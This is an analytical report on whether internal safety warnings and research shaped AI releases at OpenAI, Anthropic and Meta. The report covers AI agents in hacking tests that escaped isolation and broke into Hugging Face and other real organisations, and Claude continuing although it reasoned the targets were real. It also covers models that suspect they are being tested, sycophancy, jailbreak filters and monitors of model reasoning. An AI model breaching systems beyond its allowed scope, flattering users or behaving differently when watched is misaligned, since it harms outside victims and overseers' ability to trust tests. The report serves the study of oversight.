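Some users disliked the safer GPT-5 because they found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. Customers could choose a friendlier personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, but it announced the plan before it had the council's answer.

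The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote that the company was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company paid attention to whether users came back because people may return to a chatbot that is useful. But daily use also rises when people return because they have come to depend on ChatGPT. OpenAI set the target in the same month that it made emotional reliance a standard safety test. If a future candidate model raises daily use and does slightly worse on that test, executives will face much the same choice as they did with HH, except that they will have a measurement of the risk.

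### Points of loss

By April 2025, OpenAI had not turned its research on emotional reliance into a release test, although it probably had the technical means to do so. Phang and colleagues had used their classifiers on conversations from late 2024, and several of the classifiers detected emotional language in the chatbot's own messages. Staff could have run them on conversations from the A/B test of HH. The classifiers did not measure flattery, so they might have missed the fault, but if they had shown a jump in affectionate replies, the Model Behavior team would have had a figure to weigh against the good results.

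The team's objection reached the decision-makers, but they gave more weight to the A/B test results. OpenAI promised only afterwards that such an objection could stop a launch.

The company also did not keep what it had learned from Replika. One of the researchers on the 2024 project described the work to the Times as "going into the darkness", although colleagues had studied attachment to chatbots four years earlier. OpenAI wrote in the postmortem that even a year before, it had not seen people use ChatGPT as much for deeply personal advice. In early 2025 its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, which Krueger had tested for in 2020. The ban on adult content, the one lasting rule to come out of the Replika dispute, was also due to end.

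## Staff warnings before AI models attacked outside systems during tests, 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. A launch review would have come too late, because it takes place shortly before customers get a model. Outsiders' safety depended on how OpenAI's staff ran and watched the tests.

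Two months later, The New York Times reported that two employees had warned executives about the monitoring of tests well before the intrusion.

### The emails

The employees emailed top executives "months before" the intrusion, according to the Times story, which Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to judge the models' capabilities or to keep them secure. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no security measures.

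Times reporters saw messages containing the warning, so the employees almost certainly sent it. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is less well supported, because it comes from two people who may not have known about every step the security staff took.

Two employees said colleagues had raised such concerns for months and that the company either ignored them or acted too slowly, according to *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a retelling by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged that it needed to move faster. In this retelling, he did not dispute the emails.

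Outsiders had similar complaints. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security risks, said his team had reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. The report went unresolved in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, after which OpenAI fixed the flaw. Geoffrey Fowler had a similar experience with Microsoft in 2023, when a telephone call was more effective than a form.

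### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 26 August, OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer account, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The tests used agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Each agent should have been isolated from the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
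|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission and exchanged messages | An internal team saw an agent doing this |
| 27 June | Set off an alert in the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Caused an outage in an internal service | Security staff took the service offline, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
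| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Nobody detected it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody detected it, and Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated an alert, stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face |

OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. Its agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used someone's account at another service. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

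The Times counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into other organisations or tried to. Some of the targets were websites of American government agencies.

OpenAI's technical report says that some early signs "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary says they "should have". Both say that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although an internal team had seen an agent using it in late May. That sighting was a second warning, separate from the emails, and it did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests.

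### Did the employees warn of the fault that mattered?

According to OpenAI, the company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour. It ran them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they let the test continue.

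Other facts weaken the link between the warnings and the intrusion. OpenAI began the training runs that produced the main model in May and June, so emails sent months before the intrusion were probably about other models. A release date does not directly explain why nobody monitored tests of a model OpenAI did not intend to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's software, which the employees could hardly have predicted.

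The employees seem to have identified a general weakness that later made a particular attack harder to catch. Most useful warnings are general, since staff can rarely predict who will be attacked next. The full emails would show whether the employees mentioned hacking tests or asked for the monitors that OpenAI already had. If they did, the executives rejected a specific, available safeguard. The executives had less to act on if the employees complained only that there was too little monitoring.

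The outside investigation does not answer this. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, studied how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) covers 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, so it leaves out the sighting in May, the alert in June and any emails before them.

Older warnings at OpenAI were mostly about people stealing its technology. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, drew on five people familiar with the matter. Before ChatGPT's release in 2022, some staff had told leaders and the board that foreign governments or other outsiders could obtain the company's secrets fairly easily. One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many unrelated projects.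 OpenAI said it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories and invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

The emails are much better evidence than the longer history of security complaints that somebody foresaw the July failure. A warning that a foreign government might steal code does not cover the risk that a model under test might attack another company, though the two subjects overlap because broad internal access can help an AI agent as well as a spy.

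### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In August it found a fourth case, from January.

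The incidents at Anthropic had a simpler cause than those at OpenAI. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left them connected to the internet. In the most serious of the first three cases, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

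Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew of the open connection until the July review. Nobody has publicly produced an email or a witness to contradict this. The denial alone is weak evidence, but Anthropic volunteered these incidents, and the two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. METR may be able to check the claim, because an agreement that Anthropic described in September lets it see a wide range of records and speak to employees, who may share confidential information.

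Even if no person knew, Anthropic's files showed that in some runs Claude had written in its reasoning that the target was a real company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that nobody saw this sooner because the company monitored only some high-risk tests in real time and generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of records afterwards. The company had started a company-wide security drive in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic conceded that the drive had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

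Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had believed the systems were part of an exercise. By September it thought it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer evidence that the systems were real, and the model often continued anyway. They concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, so it knew about these tendencies but not about the open connection that made them dangerous.

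If Anthropic's account is right, there was no staff warning to act on, so handling warnings better would have made little difference. Somebody needed to check the connection before each test and read more of the records. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to make that check and to monitor every run as it happens.

### When an internal warning fails

When executives reject an employee's warning, the employee can accept the decision, resign, or tell somebody outside the company. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged staff from speaking out after they resigned. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing staff risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

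Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. His signature shows that he approved the documents, though he may not have read the clause. Within days OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise.

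In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them well enough, because those laws deal with illegal conduct and many AI risks don't involve any. They asked companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to protect staff who went public after other routes had failed.

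California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026 and grants part of this. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, and may not use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell directors and officers about reports every quarter.

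The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an unrelated product may not qualify. The employee must reasonably believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, which is similar to the threshold in OpenAI's governance framework.

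An email to a manager can count as a protected report, but if OpenAI had dismissed one of the employees who sent the emails, that employee might have struggled to show that limited monitoring of tests posed a danger serious enough to qualify. The employee's case would be stronger if the company had promised such monitoring in its published safety framework, because SB 53 penalises large developers that do not follow their own frameworks. Staff who object can therefore also rely on specific promises in a framework.

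European Union law protects more people. The whistleblower directive of 2019 covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Workers can report directly to a regulator. They can also go public if the regulator takes no appropriate action, normally within three months, or if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. But the directive works through the national laws of member states, so it is doubtful whether it would protect an employee in San Francisco from dismissal.

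According to Fortune (2026), the AI Act also requires developers of the models that pose the greatest risks to report their own serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on a separate incident, in which agents hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived.

Neither law requires executives to accept a warning, and neither clearly protects an employee who takes concerns privately to outside safety researchers. This lack of clear protection became an issue at OpenAI around the start of October, when the company dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns,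 according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied acting outside their jobs and said that OpenAI had been writing its rules for working with outside investigators while the investigation was under way. They worried that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot judge the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said at the time. But even if the dismissals were justified, unclear rules can silence people, because careful employees will avoid saying anything that might break them.

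The letter is also some evidence against the view that the company would not listen. Its writers said that, until the dismissals, they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. This is compatible with the Times account, since an executive can let staff object freely and still keep to the release date.

### Doubts about the strongest models

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Mills's more than two dozen sources, who were familiar with debates inside the two companies, also said that these models had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees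 feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Holding back a release protects customers, but the model can still harm anyone it can reach from inside the company. In the Hugging Face incident, the main model was for internal research only.

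Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how many employees share these doubts, but a petition gives a firmer number for one company. Korbak and colleagues wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, named for the idea of slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. The signatures show that concern about the speed of development went well beyond a few safety researchers, although signing does not mean that a person considers any particular model unsafe.

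There is also evidence that a warning can stop a release. 凤凰网 reported that on 28 September, the day before the Times published its story, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns. By then the company had suffered a public intrusion and several American states were asking it questions, whereas the employees who wrote the emails could offer only a prediction.

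### Outweighed by a date

If the emails are as reported, the employees' warning reached executives, who put the release schedule first, as OpenAI's leaders had done with the week of testing before GPT-4o's release. The late May sighting of agents getting onto the internet was not reported to the leaders who handled the July outage. If they had known about it, they might have kept the tests closed.

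In August, OpenAI acted on the substance of the employees' complaint by requiring monitoring of the written reasoning in all tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. The 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm came after the incident, so the on-call staff on 27 June had no such deadline.

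## Research that became release tests and safeguards at Anthropic, 2022 to 2026

Safety research at Anthropic has reached its products several times. Four examples, published between 2022 and 2026, each have a counterpart in the tests or safeguards now used for Claude: a set of tests for sycophancy, a pair of filters against weapons advice, an exercise in finding a model's hidden goal, and a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text.

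Anthropic chose to publish these successes, and most of the evidence comes from its own papers and policies. Nobody outside the company knows how many of its other findings never became release tests or safeguards.

### Tests for sycophancy

In 2022 Anthropic researchers led by Ethan Perez used a language model to write test questions automatically, which is much cheaper than paying people to write them. Some of the questions measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose one user says she supports lower taxes, another describes the opposite views, and both ask whether the government should spend less. A sycophantic model would say yes to the first user and no to the second.

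Larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often, according to the summary in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). For a company that planned to build larger models, this meant the fault would probably get worse unless somebody worked on it. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues then tested five AI assistants on longer written answers, looking for replies that matched the user's views, gave way when the user disputed a fact, or copied the user's mistakes.

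Anthropic's May 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models covered sycophancy in an alignment assessment, a broad check for deception, hidden goals and other misbehaviour by the model itself. The card came out almost two and a half years after the first sycophancy tests, but Anthropic may have used those tests internally much sooner.

It is also unclear how much of the 2022 work was used in the later assessments. By then, researchers had broadened their idea of sycophancy. Among the newer tests, SYCON Bench measures how quickly a model changes its position under repeated pressure, and ELEPHANT measures excessive validation of the way users like to see themselves. The 2022 questions dealt with opinions, so OpenAI might not have caught the flattery in the April 2025 ChatGPT update even if it had included them in its release checks.

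The paper's 63 authors, listed in full in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He is one of the two people who decide on releases under the company's safety framework. Being one of so many authors doesn't show how closely he followed the work, but he was less likely than most executives to need an introduction to it.

### Filters that a product could afford

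In January 2025, Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team described Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block a model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, methods of getting a model to answer almost any forbidden question in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argued in *Constitutional Classifiers* that these jailbreaks pose the greatest danger because a beginner needs reliable, detailed help with many steps and can't tell whether a single answer is right.

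The researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as buying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many questions and answers on both kinds of subject, which the researchers use to train two classifiers. One reads what the user types. The other reads Claude's reply as it appears and, after each word or part of a word, estimates the probability that the whole reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops. A lower threshold stops more harmful replies but also more harmless ones.

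To test a prototype, the team invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Some participants got part of the information, but none got fully detailed answers to more than six questions.

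One participant seemed to have succeeded, but the team found that a software error had let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier flagged the reply. The error was in the system around the classifier. Microsoft's red team recommends testing whole products to catch this kind of failure.

The prototype was still a poor candidate for a product. Its designers had put protection first, and it refused far more requests than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues had set conditions that any product manager would recognise: the filters must not cost too much to run, delay replies or often refuse legitimate users. They trained an improved pair of classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a new constitution on chemical weapons, and reported three results:

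- Protection: in automated tests, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers.
- Refusals: Claude refused an additional 0.38% of real users' requests, or about 380 in every 100,000.
- Computing cost: running the model took 23.7% more computing power, so every $100 of such costs became about $124.

These results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, while the improved version, which had the low refusal rate, faced automated attacks in the tests reported here. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the paper how well the filters released that May would have resisted the same 405 people.

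Anthropic switched on safeguards of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, four months after the paper. A 23.7% increase in computing is a lot at Anthropic's scale, and the researchers kept working to reduce it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes a system in which a very small detector monitors every exchange and a larger classifier, trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, provides a second stage. Of the systems the researchers compared, it needed the least extra computing and gave the strongest protection. It refused 0.05% of real requests. This rate isn't quite comparable with the earlier one, which measured the increase in refusals rather than the total, and neither separates harmless requests from the few that deserved refusal. But nearly all ordinary requests are harmless, so the fall is probably real and large.

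### The rule that made release depend on the filters

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then promises. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. GovAI notes that the company also promised to pause development and release if it could not get them ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when Opus 4 came out, still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

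The stricter set was called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had developed its classifiers to comply with this standard, and that it had hoped the policy would work as "an internal forcing function" by making safeguards a requirement for launch. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its policy worked, so a footnote in the classifiers paper is better evidence. Before Anthropic had activated the standard, Sharma and colleagues wrote there that they had done the work as part of the policy's commitments.

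Anthropic still had to use judgment in applying the rule, because its capability levels proved much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the end. In these cases Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. A less cautious company with the same rule could have argued that no model had clearly reached the capability level that required them.

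The safeguards did not cover everything. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that it had run these chats without the filters for eleven months. Even when a filter is inexpensive to run, well tested and required for public releases, staff can leave it off in other uses. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when it had monitors for dangerous reasoning but did not run them on its hacking tests.

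### A model with a hidden objective

In March 2025 a team led by Samuel Marks published an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and investigators tried to find it. Anthropic has since used the idea with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that has dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. One hidden motive explains all the habits, and investigators succeed only if they identify it.

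The exercise is useful because the organisers know what flaw was deliberately put in the model, so they can count how often a method finds it. When staff examine a new commercial model and find nothing wrong, they can't tell whether the model is sound or their methods are weak.

Anthropic published the Claude 4 system card, which included an alignment assessment, two months later. METR mentioned this assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the pilot report itself, Anthropic rated the risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 taking harmful actions on its own as "very low but not negligible".

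The short interval suggests that the exercise influenced the assessment, but planning for both may have started at about the same time, with the exercise as a rehearsal. A close connection is plausible because, according to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, one team develops methods for training Claude, tests the models and studies unexpected behaviour, so a finding may need no formal handoff.

Anthropic's researchers also used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment and studied whether it recognised tests. The speaker in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, who leads related work at Google DeepMind, said this study was one of the cases that had influenced him. His opinion lends the quality of the work some outside support, though he presumably learned about it from Anthropic's publications.

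### Turning internal activity into text

A model such as Claude turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. These activations carry information that may not appear in the answer or in Claude's written reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 7 May 2026) describes a way to put some of this information into English.

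The method uses two altered copies of the model. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The researchers measure success as follows:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

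A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.3 to 0.4 after practising on summaries of ordinary text, and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training. So after the main training, the descriptions preserve most of the variation in the numbers but still lose a good deal.

A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, so the researchers checked some descriptions in other ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 began a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the tool's description suggested that Claude already planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into numbers and added the difference to Claude's activations. The couplet changed accordingly about half the time, though some of the new lines were strange.

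Staff used the method to find the cause of a product fault about three months before they published the paper. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. During the audit before the model's release in February 2026, the method's descriptions suggested that Claude had become fixed on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

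The tool also exposed a weakness in the release tests. One test checked whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the tool's descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a common set of programming problems and under 1% in conversations with real users, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model may be behaving well because it suspects it is being tested.

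The same researchers tried the tool on the model with the hidden motive. Automated investigators using the tool found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, even without the training data, compared with under 3% for investigators that didn't have the tool. Most attempts with the tool still failed. Its descriptions also contain invented details, so staff look for recurring themes and check them by other methods.

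In May, Anthropic considered the tool too expensive for large-scale monitoring because it writes hundreds of tokens to describe one activation. Jack Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by 3 December the company was running production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He said the work had become urgent because monitors that read only a model's written reasoning may miss more as models improve, and Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team now prioritises research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

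### What seems to have helped

| Research | Later use | Interval | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy tests, 2022 | Alignment assessment in the Claude 4 system card, May 2025 | Up to about two and a half years | Inferred from the subject |
| Constitutional Classifiers, January 2025 | Safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Four months | Documented in the paper and by the company |
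| Hidden-objective exercise, March 2025 | Alignment assessment in the Claude 4 system card, May 2025 | Two months | Inferred from the timing and the team's duties |
| Activations into text, May 2026 | Audit of Opus 4.6 by February 2026, production monitors by December | Three months before publication, then seven months after | Documented for the audit and for this family of tools |

A rule that made release depend on a safeguard is the best-supported explanation for why research was adopted, but only for the classifiers. Anthropic has not named a similar rule in the other three cases. Auditors used the activation tool before its inventors had published it, so such a rule is evidently not necessary. A rule may matter most for safeguards that customers notice and that cost money, since product teams have good reasons to resist those.

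Researchers at Anthropic worked on releases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their own part in the audit of Opus 4.6, and the sycophancy and classifiers papers share at least five authors, including Perez. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, also co-wrote the classifiers paper. The inference that this closeness made the transfers faster fits the cases well, because a researcher who helps test next month's model learns at once what the staff need. But people who both invent a test and help judge a release may be slow to see what the test misses.

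The role of cheap, repeatable tests is partly documented. Automatically written questions, automated attacks on the classifiers and a model with a known hidden motive all let staff repeat the same check after a change. Anthropic says that cost kept its activation tool out of large-scale monitoring in May. Nobody has shown that the sycophancy tests entered later assessments because they were cheap. If anything, their case suggests that low cost is not enough to get a test adopted quickly, since they have the longest interval in the table.

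Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page says that another research team turns its findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. This describes the team's job, and outsiders would need a list of findings and their outcomes to judge how often such changes happen.

### The revised framework

Anthropic replaced much of its framework on 24 February 2026. It gave three reasons: the capability levels had proved too ambiguous to persuade other people of the danger, governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competition, and one company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards for future models. For example, a RAND report had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone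 against the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic describes as nonbinding and promises to grade openly. The reports, due every three to six months, explain how a model's abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together. Anthropic had issued four further versions of the policy by 8 July.

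Anthropic credits a binding requirement with producing the classifiers, which is an argument against its decision to make some later aims nonbinding. The company answers that a public goal can also put pressure on staff, and it can cite one completed goal. In February it set out, with only moderate confidence of success, to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat everyone in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page reports that the company finished on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

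This is another piece of research that became a repeatable test. But Anthropic graded its own result, and no product launch depended on it. The new approach would get a harder trial if a profitable model were ready and staff had not met one of the goals.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has checked several of Anthropic's safety reports against non-public material. It reviewed the 11 February 2026 version of the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, which METR (2026) expected the public report to follow. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research in the February Risk Report, and again expected the company to publish changes. Both times, Anthropic responded to criticism by revising the document.

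The most serious disagreement was over the Risk Report of 14 August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

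The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out the doubt. This mattered because the framework has an early warning threshold for this sort of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it found that the report had understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

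METR published a wider study the same day. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

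Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic's reason was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". This is credible, since details of how to speed up AI research would help competitors, but without the evidence readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

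In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic conceded that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not accept that its current models had already shown the required acceleration. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so the company could reach METR's practical conclusion without agreeing with the point about August.

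This dispute bears on the four transfers because outsiders know about them mainly from Anthropic. When METR could compare a public statement with the private one behind it, the public statement was more confident. But Anthropic allowed the comparison, and it disclosed the contractor conversations itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for volunteering a lot of new information, some of it alarming, on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst.

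Even candid staff can't disclose problems they have missed, such as the intrusions during the 2026 hacking tests. Rep. Casar's office dated the earliest intrusion to April and said it went undetected for about three months. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could check which research findings changed a release and which ones staff set aside.

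## Research on harm to teenagers and the rules for AI chatbots at Meta, 2019 to 2026

Meta's internal research became public mainly because employees leaked it or lawyers obtained it in lawsuits, so the available documents overrepresent the company's failures. Most of them are about Instagram, not AI, but some of the same executives later decided what Meta's chatbots could say to teenagers.

### Body image and the cosmetic filters

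In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied at Facebook, as Meta was then called. In one, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had this problem. It added that on 11 other problems, such as loneliness, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than thought it harmed. Both statements can be true, but they rely on the girls' own judgments of what caused their feelings, which a survey can't verify.

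Meanwhile, staff had proposed banning Instagram camera effects that imitate plastic surgery, and executives had argued over the proposal. Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) published a letter from six senators quoting a Massachusetts lawsuit, which alleges that senior managers and outside experts supported the ban. It also alleges that Instagram's head of policy warned that Meta would be "actively encouraging young girls into body dysmorphia", a disorder in which people fixate on imagined flaws in their looks, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, personally vetoed the ban.

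When asked about the filters at a trial in 2026, Zuckerberg said he had not found the research compelling enough to justify a broader ban, according to The Verge Today. A lawyer showed him an email from an executive who respected his decision but disagreed with it, partly because her daughter had experienced body dysmorphia. The executive expected that nobody would have hard data proving harm "for many years". Zuckerberg was right that proof was missing, but waiting for it meant keeping the filters available in the meantime, so the standard of evidence he chose largely determined the decision.

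### The survey of bad experiences, 2021

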